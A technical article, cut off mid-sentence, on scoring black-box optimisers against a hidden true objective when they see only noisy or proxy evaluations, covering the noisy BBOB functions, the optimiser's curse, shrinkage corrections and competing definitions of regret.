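# Scoring optimisers on a hidden true objective when they see only noisy or proxy evaluations

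## What the optimiser sees and what the benchmark scores

An optimiser is a procedure that searches for the best setting of something adjustable, such as the learning rate of a neural network or the wording of a prompt. In black-box optimisation, the optimiser has no formula for the quantity it should improve. It submits a candidate, gets a number back, and picks the next candidate based on the numbers so far. Researchers compare optimisers on benchmarks, which are collections of problems with an agreed way of scoring the result. In many benchmarks, the optimiser receives only noisy or approximate evaluations, and the benchmark then scores the outcome on a more accurate quantity that the optimiser never had access to.

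This arrangement is also common outside mathematical test functions. Engineers tune models on a few hundred validation examples and hope the models will perform well on all future ones. Developers train language models against a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer. Coding agents check their work against the tests they can see, and a grader then runs other tests.

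### The true objective, the proxy and the error between them

The true objective, written $f(x)$, is the quality of candidate $x$ that the benchmark cares about. Whatever number the optimiser receives in its place is the proxy, $y(x)$:

$$y(x) = f(x) + b(x) + e$$

The term $e$ is noise. It takes a new random value at every evaluation, even of the same candidate, and averages out over many evaluations. The term $b(x)$ is fixed error. It may differ between candidates, but it is the same every time a given candidate is evaluated.

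Much of the literature leaves $b$ out. *BoLT* (Chew, Hemachandra and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from language-model tuning problems, models the observed value as $f(x)$ plus a normally distributed error with mean zero. *Confidence-based Ranking with Adaptive Sampling for Noisy Black-Box Optimisation* (Halim, Singh and Ray, 2026) uses the same equation and distinguishes noise with constant variance (homoscedastic) from noise whose variance depends on $x$ (heteroscedastic), as when a simulation is stable in one region of the search space and erratic in another.

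Re-evaluation reduces noise but not fixed error. Averaging $n$ evaluations of one point divides the standard error by $\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many evaluations. A fixed error $b$ does no harm if it is the same for every candidate, because it shifts all their scores equally. If $b$ varies between candidates, the wrong one can have the best expected score, and more averaging then makes the optimiser more likely to choose it.

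Noisy test problems can contain either kind of error. COCO, a widely used benchmarking platform, has a newer noise wrapper that uses "frozen" noise, meaning that the point determines whether an error occurs and how large it is. In the notation above, this error is $b(x)$, even if it looks random on a plot. Submitting the same point again returns the same number, so an optimiser can learn more only by evaluating other points.

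Evaluations take time or money, so an optimiser usually has a budget, which is the maximum number it can use. Some benchmarks instead count how many evaluations an optimiser needs to reach a given target value. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) does this and sets no budget in advance.

The points at which the optimiser requests evaluations are its search points. The recommended point is the one it returns as its answer when the budget is spent. *Trajectory-Aware Best-Arm Identification for Local Search Allocation in Bayesian Optimization and Beyond* (2026) sets this out formally: in each round the algorithm selects a point, observes a noisy value there, and computes an estimate of the optimal point from everything observed so far. The score is the expected simple regret of that estimate. With $x^*$ for the optimum, $\hat{x}$ for the recommended point and higher values better, simple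 regret is

$$f(x^*) - f(\hat{x}).$$

The recommended point need not be a search point. An optimiser that fits a smooth surface to its observations may recommend the surface's highest point, even if it never evaluated that point. Search points need not all be good, since some serve only to gather information.

### The noisy BBOB functions

The best-known test problems of this kind come from the 2009 Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking workshop (BBOB). Hansen, Finck and colleagues (2009) defined thirty noisy functions, numbered 101 to 130, in *Real-Parameter Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking 2009*. OptunaHub's *The blackbox optimization benchmarking noisy (bbob-noisy) test suite* still distributes them, in 2 to 40 dimensions and with 15 variants of each. The optimiser has to minimise these functions.

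Each function starts as an exact formula for the height above the optimal value. The simplest is the sphere, the squared distance from the optimum. The designers apply one of three noise models to the formula's value and then add an arbitrary constant offset, so the strength of the noise does not depend on the offset. Six of the functions have moderate noise and the other 24 have severe noise.

The Gaussian model multiplies the true value by a random factor:

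$$f_{GN} = f \cdot \exp(\beta\, N(0,1))$$

where $N(0,1)$ is a standard normal draw. With $\beta = 0.01$, the moderate setting, most observed values lie within one or two per cent of the truth. With $\beta = 1$, the severe setting, about a third of them are wrong by a factor of more than 2.7 in one direction or the other. Because the noise is proportional to $f$, it shrinks as the optimiser approaches the optimum.

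The uniform model also multiplies the value, using random numbers $U$ drawn evenly between 0 and 1:

$$f_{UN} = f \cdot U^{\beta} \cdot \max\left(1, \left(\frac{10^9}{f+\epsilon}\right)^{\alpha U'}\right)$$

Here $U$ and $U'$ are separate draws and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The factor $U^\beta$ lowers the value, and the last factor raises it, by a larger multiple when $f$ is smaller. The noise therefore grows relative to the true value as the optimiser approaches the optimum. In the severe setting, $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.49 + 1/D$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, evaluating a point with a true value of 1 can then return anything from almost zero to about 200,000.

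The Cauchy model adds an error and leaves most evaluations undisturbed:

$$f_{CN} = f + \alpha \max(0,\ 1000 + I \cdot C)$$

$I$ equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and $C$ is a draw from the Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces very large values. In the severe setting ($\alpha = 1$, $p = 0.2$), four evaluations in five return exactly $f + 1000$. The fifth differs from that value by a random amount, which is usually small. Half of these differences are below 1 in size, about one in 16 exceeds 10, and about one in 160 exceeds 100. The formula cuts the error off at zero, so the constant 1000 leaves room for downward outliers.

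Averaging repeated evaluations under these noise models does not give exactly $f$. Under severe Gaussian noise the average approaches $1.65 f(x)$, because the random factor has a mean of $e^{1/2}$. The extra $0.65 f(x)$ is fixed error in the sense used above. The Cauchy model adds a constant shift of $1000\alpha$, and its upper tail is so heavy that the mean is infinite. An optimiser can get a stable value there by taking the median of repeated evaluations, but not by averaging them.

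None of the three formulas moves the optimum. For the same random draws, each gives a lower output for a lower $f$, so a better point has a better distribution of observed values at every percentile. Hansen and colleagues built this property in on purpose. They point out that the goal in optimising a noisy function is not obvious, since one user may want the lowest average and another the lowest value in bad cases. Suppose one candidate always returns 5, and another returns 0 or 9 with equal chance. The second has the lower mean (4.5) but the worse bad case. This conflict cannot arise on the 2009 functions, so scoring by the noise-free value treats all optimisers alike, whichever of these goals they are designed for. On other noisy functions, the values at the point with the better mean may vary so much that its bad cases are worse. The benchmark's designers then have to choose between the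 goals, and they usually choose the mean, as Halim and colleagues do.

### One run, step by step

The example below uses function 107, the sphere with severe Gaussian noise, in two dimensions. The optimum is at (1, −2), the offset is zero, and the optimiser has a budget of four evaluations. The run is invented, but its noise factors are typical of the model. The optimiser has access only to the search points and the last column.

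| Evaluation | Search point | True value | Noise factor | Value received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | 8 | 0.22 | 1.8 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | 2 | 1.49 | 3.0 |
| 3 | (3, 0) again | 8 | 1.35 | 10.8 |
| 4 | (2, −2) | 1 | 3.32 | 3.3 |

After two evaluations, (3, 0) looks better than (2, −1), although its true value is four times as high. The optimiser uses its third evaluation to check (3, 0) and gets 10.8, which raises that point's average to 6.3 and makes (2, −1) look better. The fourth evaluation goes to a new point, (2, −2), which has a better true value than any earlier point, but an unlucky noise factor makes it look worse than it is.

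Once the budget is spent, the optimiser recommends (2, −1), the point with the lowest average. The benchmark computes the noise-free value there, which is 2. The optimum has the value 0, so the simple regret is also 2. The optimiser had evaluated a better point, but that point had a higher average. The lowest single evaluation, 1.8, came from the worst of the three points. Benchmarks differ in which of these points they score.

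### Why benchmarks hide the truth and still score on it

The user of an optimiser wants a solution that is truly good. Someone who tunes a chemical process from noisy measurements will run the plant at the recommended setting for months, and one lucky measurement won't make that setting perform well. Halim and colleagues likewise state that noisy optimisation aims to find the optimum of the true function without the noise, and add that a black box usually cannot be evaluated exactly. A benchmark that gave the optimiser exact values would therefore test a different problem from the one its users face.

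Scoring on the noisy values would fail in another way, by rewarding luck and methods that collect many chances to be lucky. Under severe Gaussian noise, the lowest of a hundred evaluations of a single point would typically be about 8 per cent of its true value, so an optimiser could improve its score twelvefold without finding a better point. Even in a genuine search, the best observed value overstates the quality of the solution for the same reason, an effect known as the optimiser's curse.

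In the COCO design, the test functions are black boxes for the algorithm but, as Hansen and colleagues write, "explicitly known to the scientific community", so that researchers can interpret the results. The platform also shifts each function at random from one variant to the next, which keeps an optimiser from benefiting by accident from where the optimum lies. For example, *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the optimiser behind Google's tuning service. That optimiser always tries the centre of the search space first, and the optimum in the team's version of the BBOB functions was exactly there, so they had to move it to make the comparison meaningful.

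Where a benchmark records evaluations determines whether it stores the true values or the noisy ones. The example code for COCO's noise wrapper attaches the data recorder to the exact problem before adding noise, so the recorder stores true values while the optimiser receives noisy ones.

### Exact truth and estimated truth

On a synthetic function the benchmark can compute $f(x)$ to the last digit, and the designers know where the optimum is. Real tasks offer neither. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines programs that repeatedly propose a new instruction or piece of code for a language model and keep it if it scores better. The true objective there is an expectation over all tasks the system might face:

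$$f(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[r(c,x)]$$

where $c$ is the candidate, $x$ is now a task drawn from the distribution $P$, and $r$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Nobody can run all the tasks. The loop scores candidates on a finite selection set, and the benchmark has to estimate $f$ from a held-out set, tasks that played no part in the search.

The error from scoring on a finite set of tasks is noise if the loop draws new tasks for every evaluation, because it changes each time and averages out. If the loop reuses the same tasks, the error is fixed, and a candidate that happens to suit those tasks will look equally good on every repetition. *Auto Research for Materials* (2026), which lets an AI agent improve prediction models in materials science, scores every candidate on the same five partitions of the training data. This makes candidates comparable, but it also means that repeating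 an evaluation doesn't average out the error. The final score comes from a separate holdout, used once after the search has ended.

A held-out score also has sampling error. If a candidate solves half of all possible tasks, its score has a standard error of 5 percentage points on 100 held-out tasks and 0.5 points on 10,000. Two methods whose scores differ by less than the standard error may rank in the opposite order on a new held-out set.

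Chew and colleagues trained emulators, models that predict the outcome of an expensive experiment, on more than 22,000 real language-model evaluations, and set the noise to the level they had measured in the real experiments. The benchmark can then look up the emulator's exact noise-free value with little computation, but this value only approximates the one for the real task. On held-out configurations, the rank correlation between emulator and real results was 0.94 for tuning the training settings of the larger of two models, and between 0.76 and 0.84 for choosing a mixture of training data. A method that wins narrowly on the emulator may therefore not win on the real task.

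### Lower scores or a different winner

A gap between the proxy and the true objective makes the search harder for every method. Anyone choosing a method needs to know when this gap changes the methods' ranking and when it only lowers every score.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether noise changes how optimisers compare. Song and colleagues ran Google's optimiser and several established competitors on every BBOB function under all three noise models at their severe settings, and scored them on the noise-free values. The optimisers compared much as they did without noise, except that a competitor did unusually well in a few more cases. Song and colleagues hypothesise that all the methods rescale the values they observe, so the ranking of the points stays fairly stable.

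*Deep Learning for Explicitly Modeling Optimization Landscapes* (Baluja, 2017) reports a case in which noise mattered more. The problem was a sum of fifty independent waves, on which most search algorithms do well and differ little when the evaluations are exact. The objective cannot exceed about 0.96. Baluja added a new random number between 0 and 0.5 to each evaluation, and scored the methods without the noise. Two versions of simple hill climbing, which keeps any change that looks at least as good, averaged 0.690 and 0.691 over 20 trials. Two versions of a method that also fits a neural network to the points it has evaluated averaged 0.731 and 0.726. The differences between the two approaches were statistically significant.

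Suppose method A beats method B by a margin $m$ when both receive exact values, and that imperfect evaluations worsen A's score by $L_A$ and B's by $L_B$. B overtakes A when $L_A - L_B > m$. A small loss can therefore reverse the order if the methods were close and only A is sensitive to the error, while equal losses never change it, however large.

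## Why the best observed value overstates the truth

An optimiser that keeps the highest-scoring candidate tends to keep one whose error raised its score. If ten equally good candidates each get one noisy score, the top candidate wins only because its error was the most favourable. Its score is usually too high, although each score on its own was as likely to be too low as too high.

Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They studied decision analysis, in which analysts estimate the value of several investments and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They showed that a decision maker who takes those estimates at face value should expect disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Harrison and March had discussed the gap between estimated and realised value in 1984, calling it "postdecision surprise". *The Optimizer's Curse* cites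 an even earlier note, by Brown in 1974, on the apparent bias of revenue estimates for investment projects. A closely related effect in auctions is the winner's curse, in which the contractor who bids lowest for a job is often the one who most underestimated its cost.

The general result requires only that each score is right on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $c$ be the candidate with the highest score and $b$ the candidate with the highest true value. Then

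$$y_c - f_c \;\ge\; y_c - f_b \;\ge\; y_b - f_b.$$

The first inequality holds because $f_b$ is at least as large as $f_c$, and the second because $y_c$ is the highest score. The last term averages zero because $b$ is the same candidate whatever the scores are. The first term, the overstatement, therefore averages zero or more. The argument does not require normal distributions or independent errors.

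### How large the overstatement is

Smith and Winkler began with candidates that all have the same true value. If each score has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score exceeds the true value by an average of 0.56 with two candidates, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Doubling the standard deviation doubles these averages.

Real differences between the candidates make the overstatement smaller, because the best candidate then wins more often, and its own score is unbiased. Smith and Winkler measured this with three evenly spaced true values, but their simulation contained an error, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced the figures. When neighbouring values are one noise standard deviation apart, the overstatement is 0.54, not the 0.22 first printed. At two standard deviations, the best candidate wins 92 per cent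 of the time, and the overstatement is still 0.21. The original figures match the gap between the highest score and the true value of the best candidate, but the overstatement depends on the true value of the chosen candidate, which is lower on average.

In a search, the gaps between the candidates' true values are unknown in advance. A simple model treats the true values of $n$ candidates as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The optimiser evaluates each candidate once, with independent normal noise of standard deviation $s$. At $s = 2$, the noise has twice the standard deviation of the true values.

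Each observed value is the sum of a true value and a noise term. The two are independent, so their variances add up to $1 + s^2$, and the observed values are normal with standard deviation $\sqrt{1+s^2}$.

Let $k(n)$ stand for the average of the largest of $n$ standard normal draws. Observed values have the same shape as standard normal draws but are stretched by $\sqrt{1+s^2}$, and so is their maximum:

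$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best observed value}] = \sqrt{1+s^2}\; k(n).$$

There is no general formula for $k(n)$, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates values computed by numerical integration. It is 1.539 for 10 draws, 1.965 for 25, 2.508 for 100 and 2.746 for 200. It grows slowly, reaching only about 6.45 for ten billion draws.

The next step is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to come from less extreme true values. True values contribute 1 to the total variance of $1+s^2$. For normal variables, that share is also the part of any observed value that is real on average:

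$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid y] = \frac{y}{1+s^2}.$$

With $s = 2$, candidates observed at 5 have an average true value of only 1. Candidates with a true value of 5 almost never occur, so a true value of 1 with an error of +4 is about 22,000 times as likely as a true value of 5 with no error.

The optimiser picks its winner from the observed values alone. Because the candidates are independent, the scores of the losers carry no information about the winner's true value beyond what its own score gives. The same division therefore applies to the winner:

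$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true value of the chosen point}] = \frac{\sqrt{1+s^2}\; k(n)}{1+s^2} = \frac{k(n)}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}.$$

Noise thus raises the best observed value and lowers the true value of the chosen point by the same factor. The difference between them is $s^2 k(n)/\sqrt{1+s^2}$. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* derives a more general version and notes that animal breeders call it the breeder's equation. If a breeder selects the cows with the highest milk yield, their daughters' yield improves by only the heritable part of the mothers' advantage.

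Both expressions increase with $n$, so trying more candidates makes the reported score more misleading but also improves the candidate the optimiser selects. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, a blog post on Smith and Winkler's result, makes the related point that the "curse" is an over-optimistic estimate and does not mean that the optimiser decides badly. That is true when one optimiser chooses among its own equally noisy candidates, but it may not hold when we compare two optimisers by their best observed values.

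### Many points once, or fewer points several times

Suppose two methods each have a budget of 100 evaluations. Method A evaluates 100 points once each and picks the point with the highest score. Method B evaluates 25 points four times each and picks the point with the highest average score. Both draw their points from the same population as above, and the noise has $s = 2$.

For A, $\sqrt{1+s^2} = \sqrt{5} = 2.236$. Its best observed value averages $2.236 \times 2.508 = 5.61$, and the true value of the point it chooses averages $2.508 / 2.236 = 1.12$.

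For B, averaging four evaluations halves the noise to 1, so the factor is $\sqrt{2} = 1.414$. Its best average is $1.414 \times 1.965 = 2.78$, and the true value of its chosen point is $1.965 / 1.414 = 1.39$.

The best-visited score is the true value of the best point a method evaluated, and in this example it does not depend on the noise. It averages $k(100) = 2.51$ for A and $k(25) = 1.97$ for B. So A has the higher best-observed and best-visited scores, even though B returns the better point. The table repeats the calculation for other noise levels.

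| Noise $s$ | Method | Best-observed score | Best-visited score | True value of chosen point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | 2.80 | 2.51 | **2.24** |
| 0.5 | B | 2.03 | 1.97 | 1.91 |
| 1.03 | A | 3.60 | 2.51 | 1.75 |
| 1.03 | B | 2.21 | 1.97 | 1.75 |
| 2 | A | 5.61 | 2.51 | 1.12 |
| 2 | B | 2.78 | 1.97 | **1.39** |
| 4 | A | 10.34 | 2.51 | 0.61 |
| 4 | B | 4.39 | 1.97 | **0.88** |

A does better in the first two score columns at every noise level. Its best-observed score improves as the noise increases, but the point the user receives gets worse.

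With exact evaluations, A would beat B by 0.54 because it evaluates four times as many points. With noise at $s = 2$, A chooses a point that is 1.39 worse on the true objective than the best point it visited. B's loss is only 0.58. A's extra loss of 0.81 exceeds its advantage of 0.54, so B beats A. At $s = 0.5$, A loses 0.27 and B loses 0.06, so A stays ahead.

To find the crossover, set the two true values equal and square both sides. B's noise variance is $s^2/4$, so

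$$\frac{2.508^2}{1+s^2} = \frac{1.965^2}{1+s^2/4}.$$

This gives $s^2 \approx 1.06$, or $s \approx 1.03$. A is better below this noise level and B above it. At the crossover, the noise in a single evaluation is about as large as the spread of the candidates' true values. As $s$ grows, the ratio of B's true value to A's approaches $2 \times 1.965/2.508$, or about 1.57, while both values shrink towards zero.

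Four evaluations per point is close to the best even split at $s = 2$. Evaluating fifty points twice each would give 1.30, twenty points five times each 1.39, and ten points ten times each 1.30. Past a certain number of repeats, the optimiser measures a small pool of candidates very accurately.

These are all averages over many runs. In a single run at $s = 2$, luck affects the result more than the choice between A and B does, and A's point turns out better than B's about two times in five.

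### What the example assumes

The calculation assumes that true values are normally distributed, but those of real candidates often are not. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* shows how much this matters in experiments where language models rewrite their own instructions. Most rewrites were harmful and a few were disastrous, so the true effects had a long lower tail. The experiments measured how much of the winning rewrite's lead over its rivals survived on held-out tasks. With selection sets of 16 tasks, the surviving share ranged from 1 to 51 per cent across nine settings. Over selection sets of 8 to 256 tasks, the normal model predicted this share with an average error of 0.064, against 0.034 for a calculation that used the actual distribution of effects. The normal model overestimated the share where extreme effects were common. It still gives a usable first estimate,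 though heavy-tailed *errors* can do more damage than heavy-tailed true values.

The example also treats the points as independent. On a smooth function, neighbouring points have similar true values, so the true values of 100 closely packed points vary less than 100 independent draws. An optimiser that fits a surface to its observations can use each one to reduce its uncertainty about neighbouring points. A would then get some of the benefit of averaging without evaluating any point twice, and the crossover would move to a higher noise level.

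The bias also depends on whether the errors are correlated. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good candidates, each of which scores too high or too low by a fixed amount with equal chance. If the errors are independent, at least one candidate scores too high 75 per cent of the time, so the winner's score is biased upwards. If both scores always err in the same direction, the winner's score is too high or too low equally often, and the bias disappears.

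Finally, neither method uses earlier results to choose later evaluations. Most optimisers do, either by sampling near points that scored well or by repeating only the leaders. Repeating the leaders is usually more efficient than B's plan, which evaluates the worst of its 25 points as often as the best. B's repeats also would not reduce a fixed error.

### Correcting the reported value by shrinkage

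The formula for regression to the mean also provides the correction, which is to divide the best observed value by $1+s^2$. This gives $5.61/5 = 1.12$ for A and $2.78/2 = 1.39$ for B, which are the correct averages. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it moves an estimate towards the prior mean, the value expected before seeing any data.

In general, let the prior mean be $m$ and the variance of the true values $v$. After $r$ evaluations of a point with average $\bar{y}$, the shrunken estimate is

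$$\hat f = \frac{m/v + r\bar{y}/s^2}{1/v + r/s^2}.$$

The course notes *Bayesian Inference* derive this as a weighted average. The weights are precisions (one divided by the variance), so the more certain of the two sources of information counts for more. With $m = 0$ and $v = 1$, the formula reduces to $\bar{y}$ times $r/(r+s^2)$.

Even an unbiased score needs correcting. A comment on the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's explanation: "The key issue here is proper conditioning." An unbiased score averages out to the truth over many measurements of the same candidate. But the user knows only the score and wants the average true value among candidates with that score. The shrunken estimate gives that average, and it stays correct after selection because it already accounts for everything the selection was based on.

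This holds only if the prior is right, and Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy by asking where the probabilities are supposed to come from. If the true values vary more than the prior assumes, shrinkage goes too far and underestimates the value of a truly outstanding candidate.

One answer is to estimate the prior from the scores themselves. If the noise level is known, subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the scores leaves an estimate of the variance of the true values. A more general method uses Tweedie's formula, which *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes for genetics, where researchers measure the effects of very many gene variants at once. With $p(y)$ for the density of the observed scores, the formula in the present notation is

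$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid y] = y + s^2 \frac{d}{dy}\log p(y).$$

The formula does not contain the prior. Where scores quickly become rarer as $y$ increases, the slope is steeply negative and the correction is large. For normal scores with variance $1+s^2$, the slope is $-y/(1+s^2)$, and the formula again gives $y/(1+s^2)$. However, the density must be estimated from data, and an optimiser has the fewest scores in the upper tail, where the winner lies.

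In the instruction-rewriting experiments with 16 selection tasks, the winners' measured advantages differed from their held-out advantages by 5.0 percentage points on average. Shrinking the measured advantages by an estimated factor reduced this difference to 0.6 points, though the estimated factor was imprecise in any single run. Another weakness is that the same factor applies to every candidate. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) addresses this by giving each experiment its own shrinkage parameter.

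Some corrections don't use a prior. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2021) constructs estimates that account for which candidate won and are as likely to be above its true value as below it. No correction is best in every case. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares several in simulated experiments, some with data calibrated to a platform for online A/B tests. The winner's uncorrected score was the most accurate when the options differed a lot. When they were similar, the method that worked best was cross-fitting, which picks the winner on one part of the data and estimates its value on another.

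### When shrinkage changes the choice

If all candidates have the same prior and the same amount of noise, shrinkage moves every score towards the same mean by the same proportion, so their ranking does not change. The correction therefore changes the reported value within A's run and within B's, but not the recommended point.

The order can change when the candidates have had different numbers of evaluations. If a user runs both methods at $s = 2$ and must choose between their recommended points, typical scores are 5.61 for A and 2.78 for B, so A's point seems twice as good. But A's single evaluation shrinks to a fifth of its value, while B's average of four shrinks to half, so B's point is the better choice. A's point would be preferable only if its score were more than 2.5 times B's.

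Unequal noise has the same effect. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagined ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One label reads 50 and is exact. The other nine are each off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The highest label is 60, but each of those nine boxes holds 45 coins, so the box with the exact label is the best choice.

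Shrinkage leads to the right choice, the box labelled exactly 50, but only narrowly. The nine uncertain labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The dice account for 66.5 of that, which leaves about 5 for real differences between the boxes. Only 7 per cent of each label's distance from the average is therefore likely to be real, so the 60 shrinks to 49.4, slightly below the exact 50. With nine boxes the variance estimate is rough, and another set of rolls could have reversed the decision.

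Ben-Haim reaches a similar preference without a prior. The user sets a minimum acceptable value, and the method picks the option whose estimate could be off by the largest multiple of its usual error before the true value falls below that minimum. This still selects the highest score when the usual errors are equal, but it can favour a lower, more reliable score when they differ.

Whether to replace the current candidate can also depend on shrinkage, even if there is only one challenger. A change that does harm equal to one standard deviation of the noise will look like an improvement about 16 per cent of the time, and when it does, its measured effect is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average. An optimiser that accepts every measured improvement will therefore record an average gain of about half a standard deviation each time it accepts such a change, while the true objective falls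 by one standard deviation.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* derives a threshold for accepting a proposed change, assuming normal effects and independent noise. If changes have a true effect of $\mu$ on average, the optimiser should accept one only if its measured gain exceeds $-\mu$ times the noise variance divided by the variance of the true effects. Suppose changes lose 2 points on average, and the standard deviation is 4 points for their true effects and 8 points for the noise. The threshold is then $2 \times 64/16 = 8$ points. The rule is optimal for a single decision if these quantities are known and the evaluation data are fresh. In complete runs that estimated the quantities and reused the same tasks, an acceptance rule based on this reasoning did no better than accepting every change with a measured gain.

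## Which point is scored: the recommended, the best visited or the best observed

When evaluations are exact, the best point an optimiser has visited is also the one with the best observed value, and the optimiser can recommend it. With noise, the best visited, best observed and recommended points can all differ. In the earlier example, method A visited a better point than method B but recommended a worse one, so the winner depends on which point the benchmark scores. According to *Bayesian Optimization by Kernel Regression and Density-based Exploration* (2025), an oracle with access to the true values usually picks out the best queried point in benchmark experiments, whereas in the theory of noisy problems the algorithm has to choose the point itself.

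### Three definitions of regret

Astete-Morales, Cauwet and Teytaud (2018), in *Analysis of Different Types of Regret in Continuous Noisy Optimization*, compared three ways of scoring a noisy run. Their optimisers minimise, so lower values of $f$ are better here. Let $x_n$ be the $n$th search point, $\tilde{x}_n$ the recommended point after $n$ evaluations, and $x^*$ again the optimum. With the sign reversed for minimisation, simple regret is

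$$SR_n = f(\tilde{x}_n) - f(x^*).$$

Approximate simple regret replaces the recommended point with the best search point so far. It is the best-visited score, expressed as a shortfall from the optimum:

$$ASR_n = \min_{m \le n} f(x_m) - f(x^*).$$

Robust simple regret goes back to the recommended points but requires several good ones in a row:

$$RSR_n = \min_{k \le n}\ \max\{\, SR_m : k - g(k) < m \le k \,\}.$$

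The length of the streak is $g(k)$ rounded down to a whole number, and $g$ grows very slowly, like a power of $\log k$. If $g(k)$ is 20, the formula takes the worst value among the last 20 recommended points, and the score is the lowest such value at any time in the run. Researchers discussed this definition on the BBOB mailing list in 2014.

Simple regret can rise during a run, because an optimiser may replace its recommended point with a worse one. The other two regrets are minima over the whole history, so they can never rise.

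Astete-Morales and colleagues compare methods by the slope of regret against the number of evaluations $n$ on a log-log plot. With a slope of −1, ten times as many evaluations reduce the regret to a tenth. With a slope of −1/2, they reduce it to about a third. A slope of 0 means the regret falls more slowly than any power of $n$, if it falls at all. Earlier work had shown that −1 is the best slope any method can achieve in simple regret on problems of this kind.

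### Random search on the noisy sphere

The test function is the sphere, $f(x) = \|x - x^*\|^2$, with normal noise of standard deviation 1 added to every evaluation. Random search draws points uniformly from the unit cube in $d$ dimensions, evaluates each one once, and recommends the point with the lowest observed value.

Blind sampling's best-visited score depends only on how densely its points fill the cube. Among $n$ random points, the closest to the optimum is at a distance of about $n^{-1/d}$. The sphere function squares this distance, so the approximate simple regret has a slope of $-2/d$. In two dimensions the slope is $-1$, which is also the best possible slope for simple regret, so blind sampling appears to converge as fast as any method can when it is scored by its best visited point.

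Astete-Morales and colleagues prove that the expected simple regret of random search does not fall as fast as $n^{-\beta}$ for any positive $\beta$. The proof compares a small ball of good points around the optimum with a larger shell of slightly worse points. The shell's much larger volume contains many more points, so noise has many more chances to produce an extremely low value there. The points in the ball are not better by enough to offset this, so the lowest observed value comes from the shell with a probability that does not shrink as $n$ grows.

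The gap is large in a calculation for random search in two dimensions, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the optimum lies well inside the square. After a million evaluations, the best visited point has a regret of about 0.0000003, while the recommended point has an average regret of about 0.06. A hundred times as many evaluations would divide the first figure by a hundred but lower the second only to about 0.05.

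The gap narrows in higher dimensions, because random points rarely land near the optimum. In 20 dimensions the best-visited slope is only −0.1.

Evolution strategies create new candidates by adding random changes to the current one, and continue from those with the best observed values. Under strong noise, the basic versions stall at some distance from the optimum, and Astete-Morales and colleagues conjecture that they have the same slopes as random search.

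### Methods that never visit their answer

Shamir's 2013 algorithm for quadratic functions has the opposite problem. It keeps an estimate of the optimum, and at each step it evaluates one point at a fixed distance $\varepsilon$ from it, in a random direction. Multiplying the observed value by the direction gives a very rough estimate of the gradient, which is right on average up to a constant factor. The algorithm uses this to take a small step, and the steps shrink over time. It recommends the average of the more recent half of its estimates of the optimum.

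Shamir proved that the expected simple regret of this method has the optimal slope of −1. But the points it evaluates do not approach the optimum, because they always stay $\varepsilon$ away from the current estimate. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, their regret levels off at about 0.09 however accurate the recommended point becomes, so the slope for visited points is 0.

An older method by Fabian also estimates gradients, using differences between pairs of evaluations. The distance between its search points and its recommended point shrinks like $n^{-\gamma}$, where the user sets $\gamma$. Simple regret falls fastest with settings that require a small $\gamma$, which keeps the search points away from the recommended point for a long time. One such setting, with $\gamma = 0.1$, gives a slope that approaches −0.8 for simple regret but only −0.2 for visited points.

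The table lists the slopes and how firmly each is established.

| Method | Simple regret | Best visited |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0 (proved) | $-2/d$ (proved) |
| Evolution strategy, one evaluation per point | 0 (conjectured) | $-2/d$ (conjectured) |
| Evolution strategy with growing re-evaluation | $-1/2$ (conjectured) | $-1/2$ (conjectured) |
| Shamir | −1 (proved) | 0 (conjectured) |
| Fabian, tuned for simple regret | close to −1 (proved) | close to 0 (proved) |

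A theorem by Astete-Morales and colleagues partly supports the conjecture about Shamir's algorithm. It proves a slope of 0 for any method whose recommended points converge to the optimum with probability one while its search points stay at a constant distance from them. Shamir's own result does not establish that convergence, because it concerns the average regret, which does not guarantee convergence in every run. For evolution strategies with re-evaluation, experiments support the slope of −1/2, and an earlier theorem shows that the usual versions cannot do better.

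### Evaluations that only improve the score

A method can improve its best-visited score with evaluations that have no effect on its answer. Shamir's algorithm, for example, can be modified to spend every second evaluation on the currently recommended point and discard the result. This doubles the number of evaluations needed to reach any given recommended point, but the slope on visited points can go from 0 to −1. The change does little harm, since the best-visited score then tracks the quality of the recommended points.

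Astete-Morales and colleagues also construct a case where the extra evaluations make the score misleading. They start from an evolution strategy that evaluates each new candidate many times. In each generation they add many "fake" offspring, drawn from the same distribution as the real ones. The method evaluates each fake once and discards it, so the fakes never influence the search. With nine real offspring per generation, the fakes use a tenth of the budget.

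Suppose the simple regret of this strategy has a slope of −1/2. After $n$ evaluations, its current point is then at a distance of about $n^{-1/4}$ from the optimum, and the offspring scatter around it with a similar spread. The number of fakes in the latest generation is proportional to $n$, so the closest of them is nearer to the optimum by a further factor of $n^{-1/d}$. Squaring the distance gives

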